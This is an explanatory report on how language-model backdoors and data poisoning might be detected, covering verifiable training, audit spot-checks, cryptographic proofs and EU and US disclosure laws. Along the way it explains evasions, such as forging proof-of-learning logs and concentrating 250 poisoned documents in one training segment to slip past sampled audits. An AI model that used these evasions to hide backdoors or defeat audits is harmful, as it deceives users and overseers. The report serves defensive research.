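Modified copies of models receive even less scrutiny. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, count more than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that somebody has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Individuals upload most of these models, some of which have millions of downloads. Finding that such a copy differs from the original would not reveal a backdoor, because all of these models are supposed to differ. The team also tried to disable known backdoors in 16 other models by altering the models' internal activity. A method that did not require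 knowing the trigger worked no better than random alterations.

### What researchers can prove without the training data

One kind of backdoor can be checked for with a mathematical proof because it is in the model's computation graph, the sequence of operations that turns an input into an output, rather than in the weights. Servers usually run several users' requests through the graph together, in a batch, to save time. An attacker who can edit the graph could add a few operations that send one user's answer to another whenever a prompt begins with a secret code.

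Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, built a program that can prove a graph free of such leaks. The team, from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, adapted a method that security researchers use to track sensitive data through software:

1. The program numbers the users in a batch and labels every value in each user's input with that user's number, so user 3's values start as (3, 3). Weights get a neutral label because they belong to no user.
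2. It follows the labels through every operation, recording the lowest and highest user number that could have influenced each value. Combining values labelled (a, b) and (c, d) gives the label (min(a, c), max(b, d)).
3. It checks the labels on the outputs. If part of user 3's output has the label (2, 3), another user's data may have influenced it.

Once two users' labels have mixed, no later combination can separate them, so an attacker cannot hide a leak by adding more operations.

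The team ran the program on 1,680 model files from a collection on Hugging Face. It proved 361 free of leaks between users, found leaks in 269, and was inconclusive for the other 1,050. The method works only if the size of every table of numbers in the graph is fixed in advance, and it does not yet cover every operation that models use.

The 269 leaks were unintentional and came from a common way of saving memory, which is to round the model's numbers to a coarser scale. An operation set this scale from the largest and smallest values in the whole batch, so one user's input could slightly change how the model rounded another's. Küchler and colleagues think this would be difficult to exploit, but it had gone unnoticed in hundreds of files.

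Each proof covers only the input sizes tested, so a backdoor that activates at another size could go undetected unless someone checks every version in use. The proof also assumes that the software runs the graph as written, and it doesn't cover indirect leaks such as differences in response time. Within those limits, it provides certainty that tests of a model's behaviour can't. Checking even the most complex files took less than 30 minutes and required no training data or knowledge of what the weights do.

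For the same reason, it can't detect a backdoor in the weights. A model that wrote insecure code for Tibetan customers would pass, because each customer's code would depend only on that customer's own prompt.

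## Proving which data and code produced a model

Published data are evidence about a model only if outsiders can link them to its weights, and since 2021 researchers have proposed several ways to do this. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest complete pretraining run so far that outsiders can repeat step by step with identical results. The model has 1.61 billion parameters, about a thousandth as many as the Pro version of *DeepSeek-V4*.

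### Why retraining does not settle it

Hardly anyone could afford to check a leading model by retraining it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per token for each parameter the token passes through, or about 10²⁵ operations for the Pro version of *DeepSeek-V4*. That is roughly 2,500 times as many as for OPEN-1B, whose training occupied 48 Nvidia H100 chips for four weeks. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government checking models this way would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined.

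Even an auditor who could afford to repeat the training would probably end up with different weights, because computers round their results, and the order in which they add numbers can change the rounded answer. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01.

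Training involves enormous numbers of long sums. Graphics chips (GPUs) split each sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different chips split it differently. They also differ in whether they round once or twice when they multiply and add, in how they treat numbers very close to zero, and in which random numbers they produce from the same seed. The resulting discrepancies start in the last digits and grow because each update builds on the one before.

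Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, the same seed and the software's deterministic settings switched on. Each type of GPU produced the same weights every time, but the weights differed between types. An auditor who retrains a model and gets different weights therefore can't tell whether the developer lied or just used another type of GPU.

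### Checking a log of the run

One response is to check short stretches of training and accept small differences. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed such a scheme mainly to help the owner of a stolen model prove that it had done the training:

1. During training, the developer saves the weights every k steps. It also records which examples went into each batch, signatures of the data, and the training settings.
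2. In a dispute, it hands this log to a trusted verifier.
3. The verifier loads one saved state, repeats the next k steps and measures how far the result is from the next saved state. If the distance is below a threshold δ, the stretch passes.
4. To save computing, the verifier checks only the largest updates in each pass through the data, on the theory that a forged log will contain big jumps.

The scheme doesn't change training, but the logs can be huge. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that saving the weights of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, would take 2.78 gigabytes per step.

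Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computing as honest training. A few months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described forgeries that took less. In one attack, the forger invents saved states that are each within δ of the next, then adjusts the training examples until repeating the training between two saved states barely changes the weights. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only if the saved states were many training steps apart, which the verifier can forbid.

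Fang and colleagues' own attacks worked across different settings and took a fraction of the computing. They exploited the scheme's tolerance for noise and its rule of checking only the largest updates. A forger who knows the rule can include a few large, genuine updates, and the verifier will check those instead of the forged ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can make the scheme provably robust without a better theory of how noise affects training. The models in this debate were also small, including an image classifier with about 270,000 weights.

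A thief forges a log to avoid the cost of training. A developer with a backdoor to hide has already paid for the training and may be willing to spend more on the cover-up. Choi and colleagues set out to deal with this stronger adversary. In their scheme, proof of training data, the developer gives an auditor the data, the code and the saved weights. The auditor still reruns a few segments, but first applies a cheaper test to all of them. It relies on the fact that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. For an example d and weights W, the test computes

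M(d, W) = average error on unseen examples − error on d

M should rise sharply in the first saved state after the segment that contains d. If it doesn't, the model probably did not train on d at that point. Testing 1 per cent of the examples takes about 1.3 per cent of the computing used for training.

Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and on published Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. In the GPT-2 experiments, they detected logs combined from two runs, invented intermediate states, and segments that omitted as little as 5 per cent of the declared data.

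Secret additions to the training data are harder to find because the auditor can't test examples it doesn't know about. It has to notice an unusually large change in the weights or happen to rerun the right segment of training. The smallest addition in the experiments was 5 per cent of one segment, about 25 million tokens. By comparison, the 250 documents that taught models to produce gibberish came to 420,000 tokens, less than 0.1 per cent of such a segment. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. It also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, a large part of modern post-training, because much of the data is generated during training.

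### Fixing the order of the data

An auditor can repeat a training step only if they know which examples went into it. The order of the batches also matters because each batch pushes the weights in some direction, so an attacker who chooses the order has some control over the final weights, even if every document is harmless. A forger can also choose supposedly random starting weights that are already close to those of the model they want to produce.

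Choi and colleagues take both choices away from the developer by deriving them from the data. The developer computes a hash of every document, joins the hashes together with a number r, and hashes the result:

seed = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₙ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function and ∘ means joining end to end. A public random-number generator turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the documents. Adding a document, or changing a single letter in one, produces a completely different order, so an attacker can't tailor a document to a particular moment in training. A developer that trains in stages can compute a new seed for each stage.

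The developer picks r, a 32-bit number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. This lets it choose from about 4.3 billion orders of the training data, although it would have to train on each one to see the effect. It would have no choice if it first published the hash of its data and r then came from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at fixed times.

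The design in *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses a beacon to choose which training steps the auditor reruns. The developer first commits to its records by publishing a hash of them, and the beacon produces the number that determines the sample only after that. If the developer knew the sample in advance, it could train honestly on those steps and cheat on the rest. The prototype shows that the rerunning works, but it drew its random numbers locally and did not check that each batch came from the committed dataset, so those parts of the design remain untested.

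### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Any tolerance for rounding differences can let an attacker hide small changes within it. Srivastava and colleagues remove the differences instead. The developer trains at higher precision than the final model needs and rounds after every layer, which usually erases the discrepancies between chips. It fails when values fall on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if one chip computes 0.4999 and another 0.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 0 and 1. The developer therefore records which way it rounded each value close to a boundary, and the auditor copies those decisions when repeating the training.

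With this log, an auditor using a different GPU got exactly the same weights. The two sides can compare hashes of their saved weights. If the final hashes differ, they compare hashes from the midpoint of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. For a run with 81,000 saved states, 17 comparisons are enough to find the step where they diverged. A judge can repeat that step alone to see who is right.

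In tests by Srivastava and colleagues, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The largest model they tested was GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, fine-tuned on Shakespeare, and its logs took up about 20 megabytes per training step. The auditor must repeat the whole run and have access to the data, weights and code. A dishonest developer could also falsify some rounding decisions and choose among the slightly different models that result. Srivastava and colleagues doubt that this gives enough control to plant a particular backdoor, since all of those models still come from the declared data, but they leave the question open.

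OPEN-1B needs no rounding log, because its software makes every chip do the arithmetic the same way. The software adds numbers in a fixed order, applies a single rounding rule, and computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position. The order of the data depends only on the seed and the corpus, however many machines take part. Someone with a single Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer can therefore repeat a step that ran on 48 chips and compare the result bit by bit.

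Gensyn, the company that trained the model, published its pretraining data, its code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundred steps. Repeating all 80,957 steps on one H100 would take about 3.7 years, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check a few steps each. How much assurance this gives depends on how many steps they check. The volunteers also rely on Gensyn's proprietary library for the arithmetic, so a cautious auditor would want an independent version.

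Repeatability made training about five times slower than with standard software. Partly for that reason, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on only a tenth as much text as the comparable OLMo 2 model, and OPEN-1B scored lower on benchmarks (25.4 on average, against 31.9). Few commercial developers would accept such a penalty for a leading model.

Much of the slowdown comes from supporting different kinds of hardware. Exact repetition adds less time when the auditor uses the same type of chip and the same software as the developer. Xia and colleagues' method added 13 to 50 per cent to the training time of a 7-billion-parameter model, depending on the length of the texts. They exactly repeated 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. These runs used LoRA, which trains a small add-on, so they involved far less computing than pretraining a model of that size.

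### What a spot check can catch

Most of these schemes save work by rerunning only a sample of the training. If the auditor reruns each segment with probability p and the developer has altered k of them, the chance of hitting at least one altered segment is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table gives the result for an auditor who reruns 1 per cent of the segments.

| Altered segments | Chance of hitting at least one |
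|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 250 | 92% |
| 300 | 95% |

If a developer secretly added 250 poisoned documents, each in a different segment, the auditor would very probably catch one, provided that rerunning is exact. A developer who understood the formula would put them all in one segment. They would total 420,000 tokens, only 9 per cent of a typical OPEN-1B training step, and the chance of catching them would fall to 1 per cent. The experiments that established the figure of 250 scattered the documents at random, so they don't show whether a backdoor would last through the rest of pretraining if the documents were all together. Adding them near the end would leave less training that could remove the backdoor.

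A direct edit to the weights also needs only one altered step. As Xia and colleagues explain, every later step can be correct because it applies the declared procedure to the corrupted weights. An auditor would have to rerun 95 per cent of the training to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one bad segment. Three hundred auditors who each independently rerun a random 1 per cent would have the same chance, but together they would do three times the work of the original run. A hundred auditors could cover everything if they divided the segments among themselves.

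An auditor might do better by focusing on training steps that look unusual. In ReplayAudit, the developer reports how much the model's error and weights changed at each step, and the auditor draws 80 per cent of its sample from the 15 per cent of steps with the most unusual figures. When a trainer had secretly quadrupled the learning rate at five steps out of 100, the auditor needed 12 checks for a 90 per cent chance of picking one of them, compared with 37 under random sampling, and the audit took about half as long. When the trainer had skipped five updates, none of those steps looked unusual, so the auditor needed 46 checks, more than with random sampling.

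Xia and colleagues calculated these sample sizes knowing where the cheating was, which a real auditor would not know. A dishonest developer could also report smoother figures than it observed. Their tests on real models involved false reports, skipped updates and changed learning rates, so they don't show whether steps with a few poisoned documents would stand out.

### Checking every step against backdoors

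If a single bad training step is enough to plant a backdoor, it may be better to check every step, even if less thoroughly. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) propose such a method, called Proof-of-Training-Steps, in *Pots* and test it directly on backdoors. After each step, the developer gives an auditor the new weights and the batch it claims to have used. The auditor repeats the step from the previous weights on that batch, but only for the last layer or last few layers, and measures how far the result is from the developer's. The threshold for this difference is based on the normal variation between honest runs. For some models, a check was three times as fast as the training step.

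The team fine-tuned four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. One backdoor made them refuse ordinary requests when the trigger was present, and another made them comply with harmful ones. With 10 per cent of a batch poisoned, the refusal backdoor worked on between 16 and 56 per cent of triggered prompts. At that level, checking the last layer alone exposed the false batch in three of the four models. For the fourth, a version of Llama, the last layer was enough only when 50 per cent of the batch was poisoned, though including a few more layers made the check more sensitive. If the developer also hid three extra poisoned steps, the discrepancy more than tripled.

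These backdoors were crude. With a quarter of the batch poisoned, Llama refused 88 per cent of prompts with the trigger but also 32 per cent of those without it, which users would soon notice. Poison scattered through pretraining would be far more dilute. One poisoned document of typical length would make up about 0.04 per cent of an OPEN-1B batch, compared with 10 per cent in the weakest of these attacks, and its effect could easily be lost in normal variation. The method also requires identical hardware and becomes less accurate when the auditor checks several steps at once. Since the auditor has to follow training as it happens, the method suits a company guarding against its own insiders better than an outsider judging a finished model.

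Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a program that runs next to the training software. At each step, it takes a fingerprint of the weights and the data and signs it into a chain. It also repeats 1 per cent of the steps in full. The fingerprint taken at the end of one step has to match the one at the start of the next, so editing the weights in between breaks the chain. Anyone can check the resulting certificate on a single processor core, without repeating the training.

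Liu and Sharma tested the method on a 2-billion-parameter model over a short stretch of 100 million tokens, where it added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use. It almost always caught added, removed and substituted data in the quantities that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning. In these tests, the altered data were spread evenly over the run. By the formula above, replaying 1 per cent of the run would usually miss a false batch confined to one step.

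The scheme also depends on part of the checking program staying out of the developer's control while it runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the developer cannot forge, copy or modify it. This may be enough against an ordinary researcher who exaggerates results, their main concern, but a company or state that wanted to hide a backdoor would have the skills and motive to break the disguise.

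### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation followed certain rules without revealing its inputs. A developer would publish hashes that commit it to particular data and weights without disclosing them, along with a proof that training on the committed data produced the committed weights. The verifier doesn't have to rerun the training or trust an auditor, and the proof covers every step rather than a sample. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that the training procedure remains visible, because the verifier has to know which rules the proof is about. Many companies treat that procedure as a trade secret.

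The obstacle to these proofs is the amount of computing they require. *zkDL* (2023) presented what it called the first such proof for deep learning, and Liu and Sharma report that it takes just under a second per training step for a network with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, each step of a 32-billion-parameter model would take nearly an hour to prove, and pretraining involves many thousands of steps. Other systems are slower. Srivastava and colleagues cite one from 2024 that needed 22 minutes to prove one step on 16 images, also for a network with 10 million parameters. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes newer work on combining the proofs of many steps into one.

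Proving how a model was fine-tuned is more realistic than proving a full training run because most of the weights stay fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that the developer used only approved data from a committed set and did not skip or reorder any updates. The proof hides the examples and which of them went into each batch.

Another way to save computing is to prove less. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every training step from proofs of a single property of the result. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides a single-property proof. The developer commits to its final weights, an auditor then chooses some test texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Proving time doesn't depend on how long training took. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the operations the system covers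 took 131 seconds. This kind of proof is almost useless against backdoors, because the auditor is unlikely to choose a text that contains the trigger.

ZkAudit, which the survey also describes, would be more useful. The developer proves once that its committed data produced its committed weights. Auditors can later ask the developer to compute a function of the data and weights and prove that the answer is correct. An auditor who suspected that the phrase "seven copper lanterns" was a backdoor trigger could in principle ask how many training documents contain it, and get a reliable answer without seeing any of them.

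### Secure hardware

Attested training runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of a chip that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. The chip measures the code and data that go in, runs the training, and uses a secret key that the manufacturer built in to sign a statement of what it ran. Anyone can check the signature. The data and weights stay private, and attestation adds little computation compared with a zero-knowledge proof.

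Attested training requires the user to trust the chip maker instead of the developer. Zingg and colleagues think this may be worthwhile, since the two are different parties. But they report that researchers have shown attested training to be viable only for small models and for fine-tuning, mainly because of hardware limits. Srivastava and colleagues also warn that if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU, every guarantee is lost. A developer with thousands of GPUs in its own buildings would have many chances to try.

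### Checking data that stay secret

Some of these methods could let outsiders check which data and code produced a model, even if its developer refuses to publish the data. The table shows who has to see the data and the weights for each method.

| Method | Who sees the data and weights | Largest language model shown |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Auditor | 1 billion, published checkpoints |
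| Srivastava and colleagues | Auditor | 117 million, fine-tuning |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Everyone | 1.61 billion, full pretraining |
| Seddik and colleagues | Auditor | 1.5 billion, fine-tuning |
| Xia and colleagues | Auditor | 14 billion, LoRA fine-tuning |
| Liu and Sharma | Nobody else needs to see the data | 2 billion, short pretraining runs |
| Liang and colleagues | Nobody else, but the proof covers only test performance | 13 billion, finished models |
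| Attested training | Nobody else | Small models and fine-tuning |

Even if an auditor has to see everything, the developer need not make it public. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both the developer and the auditor trust. The developer would give the auditor only hashes in advance, and the data and weights would never leave the cluster. Exact replay like Gensyn's could work the same way, although Gensyn chose to publish everything.

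Developers can already publish a hash of their full dataset, including the order of the documents, before training starts. This doesn't slow training or reveal what the documents contain. If the model later misbehaves and investigators obtain the data, they can use the hash to confirm that nobody has removed or changed anything since. The hash doesn't prove that the developer trained on that data, but it stops the developer from inventing a more innocent dataset afterwards.

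### A faithful record of poisoned data

All these methods check whether the developer did what it declared, so a model trained exactly as declared will pass even if the declared data contain poison. Xia and colleagues state that their system is not meant to catch harmful data that the developer has committed to. About 80 per cent of OPEN-1B's data is web text from public collections, and Gensyn relied largely on the filters that the compilers of those collections had applied. If an outsider had slipped 250 poisoned documents into those collections, every step of the training run would still pass the audit.

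Proof of provenance does not protect against poisoned text that outsiders post on the web. It does constrain insiders and dishonest developers, who could no longer train on hidden documents or edit the weights without creating a mismatch between the model and its declared data and code. They would have to put the poison in the declared data, where a search might find it. This constraint is weaker if the poisoned documents look innocent or if only a few auditors may see them.

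A record also has to cover everything that shaped the weights. OPEN-1B's record covers pretraining, but most users want an assistant or an agent, which requires post-training, and a developer could plant a backdoor at that stage even if pretraining was clean. Reinforcement learning would be especially hard to replay when the model learns by using websites or other outside software, because these may respond differently during the replay. Any model that wrote some of the training text would need a record too.

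## What developers disclose, what laws require and what auditors ask for

Outsiders can search training data, replay a training run or compare checkpoints only if the developer gives them the material. Most large developers release little or none of their training data, and the disclosure laws passed so far do not require them to.

### What companies publish

The most detailed comparison of companies is an annual survey by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, mostly about their main model. Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the researchers collected public information. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies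 could then contest their scores or disclose more.

The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Twenty of the indicators concern training data. Twelve of these cover how the company acquired its data, such as which licensed sources it used and where its synthetic text came from. Three cover how and why it processed the data before training. The other five cover the data's size, languages and subject matter, whether any third party has direct access to the data, and whether the company describes the data well enough for someone else to recreate them. The table shows the share of indicators on data acquisition and data properties that each company satisfied.

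| Company and model | How it acquired its data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 92% | 0% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 58% | 40% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% |
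| Midjourney, Mistral and xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta let anyone download their models' weights, but the only property of the data that each disclosed was its size.

Even a high score might not help anyone find a backdoor. Many of the indicators cover only a company's five largest sources of a given kind, and poisoned documents could come from a smaller one. Direct access for a third party would be far more useful. IBM earned the point for providing it, but its models are fairly small. The company reported in the survey that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million to build. Wan and colleagues found that the companies whose models probably took the most computing power were the most secretive about how much they used.

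The average score was 58 in 2024. The fall since then partly reflects harder questions, since 55 of the 100 indicators are new and only nine are unchanged. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing it used for training. Companies scored poorly on training data in all three editions, according to the survey's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

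Wan and colleagues say that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing their data. They also argue that outside pressure cannot fully explain the lack of disclosure, because some companies disclose nearly everything while others disclose nothing.

The survey leaves out universities and non-profit organisations, which developed many of the most open models. Zingg and colleagues include these developers in their October 2026 classification. All the models they list that are not fully closed have open weights, and these models fall into four groups.

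| Weights | Training data | Training pipeline | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Closed | Closed | Llama 4, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Gemma 4, Mistral Large 3, Kimi K2 |
| Open | Closed | Open | ALIA (Spain) |
| Open | Open | Closed | Zamba2, Jupiter-N-120B, SEA-LION v1 |
| Open | Open | Open | OLMo, Pythia, Marin, Apertus 1.5, SmolLM3, Nemotron 3, OpenELM |

Apple's OpenELM and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 are in the most open group, although both companies declined to take part in the transparency survey. A company can publish one model in full and disclose little about its others.

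"Open" data can also have gaps. NVIDIA withholds some of the Nemotron 3 data because it has no right to redistribute it, and a small fraction of the data for SmolLM3 is not public. A developer that published 99 per cent of a corpus of 15 billion documents would still be withholding 150 million. Poisoned documents that an outsider had posted on the web would probably be in the published part, but an insider or a dishonest developer could put them in the withheld part.

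### The European Union's public summary

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to require disclosure. One test of these laws is whether they would help anyone find 250 poisoned documents, the number that reliably planted a backdoor in experiments where the backdoor made models output gibberish.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content they used to train any general-purpose model, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. This requirement has applied to new models, including those with open weights, since 2 August 2025. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The summary for a model like DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is therefore not yet due.

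The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what a company must publish about its training data. The company must name its large public datasets and describe its other sources in general terms. It must also list the top 10 per cent of the web domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of text taken from each. It gives the total amount of data as one of three very broad ranges and does not have to disclose the exact mix.

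This list would rarely lead anyone to 250 documents. An attacker could post one document on each of 250 small websites, none of which would make the list. If the attacker used a large forum instead, it would be listed along with every other large website, but the list does not show which pages the company used. The list could be of some use to an investigator who already suspected a particular website. The European Commission also recommends, but does not require, that companies answer questions about unlisted domains from people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders.

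The summary is more useful for tracing text written by other models, which can pass on a backdoor even when it looks harmless. A company must name any general-purpose model on the market that it used to generate training data. It only has to describe other models, including its own unreleased ones. This gives an investigator a list of models to check next, but the summary doesn't provide the means to check them.

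The summaries would be more useful against poisoning if companies also said which version of Common Crawl they used. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that its publisher updates periodically. Most companies say they used it but don't say which version, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Knowing the version, an investigator who suspected a particular trigger could search it for documents containing that trigger. The investigator still would not know which of those documents had passed the company's filters, but would have far fewer to examine.

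The summary's accuracy also depends on the company's honesty. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may check that a company has filled in the form correctly, but it does not check whether the company used particular content. The Commission's notice mainly discusses copyright, privacy, discrimination, research and competition, and the form was never meant as a security measure.

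Companies were slow to publish the required summaries. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) criticized OpenAI, Google and Mistral for releasing major models without a meaningful summary. By late March 2026, only four companies had published one, all for small or open-source models, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). When the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, had found 39 summaries and counted 20 missing. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* later listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. These figures do not give a compliance rate, because one summary can cover several models. OpenAI now says it publishes summaries for its models.

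The lab scores the summaries for transparency and usefulness, using a method from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). It reports that many summaries are vague, incomplete or hard to find. The researchers' article in Tech Policy Press, *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, says that open-source developers do best. It also says that, despite the form's serious shortcomings, the summaries are the best chance for now of learning what goes into models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT.

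Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models itself and restrict their sale in the EU, as The Next Web reported that month in "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...". The power to evaluate models matters more for finding backdoors than the summary does. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code. If its experts had the weights, they could run the detectors researchers have developed. Article 92 doesn't mention training data, so it is less clear that they could search that too.

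### American state laws

California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic would not help anyone find a poisoned document, because they described the data broadly and gave no details of specific datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

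Other state laws regulate how companies manage serious risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must also publish safety frameworks, and they must report incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, "New York RAISE Act", November 2026).

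Neither law would give an outsider any training data to search. Incident reports could help other users, but only after someone has triggered a backdoor and caused noticeable harm. The protection for whistleblowers may be more useful if the developer planted the backdoor, because some of its employees would probably know. One of them could tell investigators which documents or training steps to examine. Employees cannot report poisoned data that an outsider planted without their knowledge.

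Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026). If auditors only checked whether a company had followed its own safety framework, they would look for poisoned data only if the framework called for it. They could do much more with access to the model's weights and training data.

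### Inventories and signatures

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. When someone finds a flaw in a component, companies can check their lists to see whether they are affected. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can also describe AI models and datasets. A language model's bill of materials could name its base model, every training dataset, and the version and hash of each.

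Lists of the dataset versions used to train each model would not reveal the 250 documents. But if someone found the documents in one version of a public dataset, anyone with the lists could identify every model trained on that version. This would be especially useful because many developers draw on the same web archives. The benefit depends on developers listing their data completely and honestly, and Zingg and colleagues cite research showing that even some supposedly fully open models have poor records of where their data came from.

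Model signing protects the finished file. The developer signs a hash of the weights with a private key, and users check the signature with the matching public key. This is safer than publishing the hash alone, because an attacker who imitates the developer's website can post altered weights with a matching hash but can't forge the developer's signature. Users still need to get the public key from a source they trust. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models in 2025.

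A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the model file since the developer signed it. This protects users against a third party who adds a backdoor and redistributes the model. The signature will still be valid if the training data was poisoned or an insider edited the weights before signing.

### The dispute over openness

Some developers already publish nearly everything and believe this makes their models more trustworthy. Zingg and colleagues cite the developers of Marin, a fully open model, as an example. Supporters of OLMo and Apertus can make the same argument. If anyone can examine the data, code and weights, users don't have to take the developer's word, and many independent reviewers may notice what its staff missed.

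Zingg and colleagues reply that users of a fully open model still have to trust its developer, because they can't confirm that the published data produced the weights and can't review all the data. They also argue that openness has drawbacks, some of which affect the public.

Openness also helps attackers. Anyone with the weights can cheaply fine-tune a model to remove its safety training, and attacks developed on one model sometimes work on others. Published data can show attackers which languages the safety training barely covers, and harmful requests in those languages are more likely to succeed. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them. Repairing them is also difficult, since further training sometimes only makes a fault harder to detect. The surest repair is to retrain from scratch, but the developer still can't make people stop using the old version.

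Most of this is an argument against publishing weights, and mainly concerns misusing a model rather than planting backdoors in it. If a model's weights are already public, as DeepSeek V4's are, publishing the training data as well would give attackers much less additional help. Zingg and colleagues' objection about repairs does apply to backdoors, because copies of a backdoored open model would stay in use after someone found the trigger.

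Publishing training data also exposes developers to lawsuits, because an author can search a public corpus for a particular book and prove that the developer used it. Fear of such suits has already led developers to publish less data. Developers who publish their data may also have to train on worse text, because owners who would license valuable text for private use are unlikely to let a developer publish it.

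But secrecy does not prevent lawsuits. Anthropic, which doesn't publish its training data, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, as Wan and colleagues note. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled that song lyrics an OpenAI model memorised and reproduced were infringing copies, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Rights holders can sometimes build a case from a model's output alone. Access to the training data makes that easier, so developers that publish it still take on more legal risk.

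The case for openness is strongest in research. Zingg and colleagues themselves say that much of what researchers know about language models' vulnerabilities was learned from open-weight models and later applied to closed ones. Backdoor research depends on open models too. Pythia's developers had published its checkpoints, which let Souly and colleagues test whether earlier clean training protects a model, and OLMoTrace could link outputs to training documents because OLMo's data were public. People who use only closed models also benefit, because the developers of those models can adopt the methods.

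Openness also lets users run some checks they could not otherwise do themselves. Anyone who suspects a trigger can search a published corpus for it. Attested training, in which secure hardware signs a record of what it ran, can convince the general public only if the data, code and weights are all available to compare with the record. Zingg and colleagues accept that better tools for scanning data, or attested training at a larger scale, would strengthen the case for publishing data. Developers can't be sure when such tools will arrive, and a corpus they keep secret now may be hard to reconstruct later.

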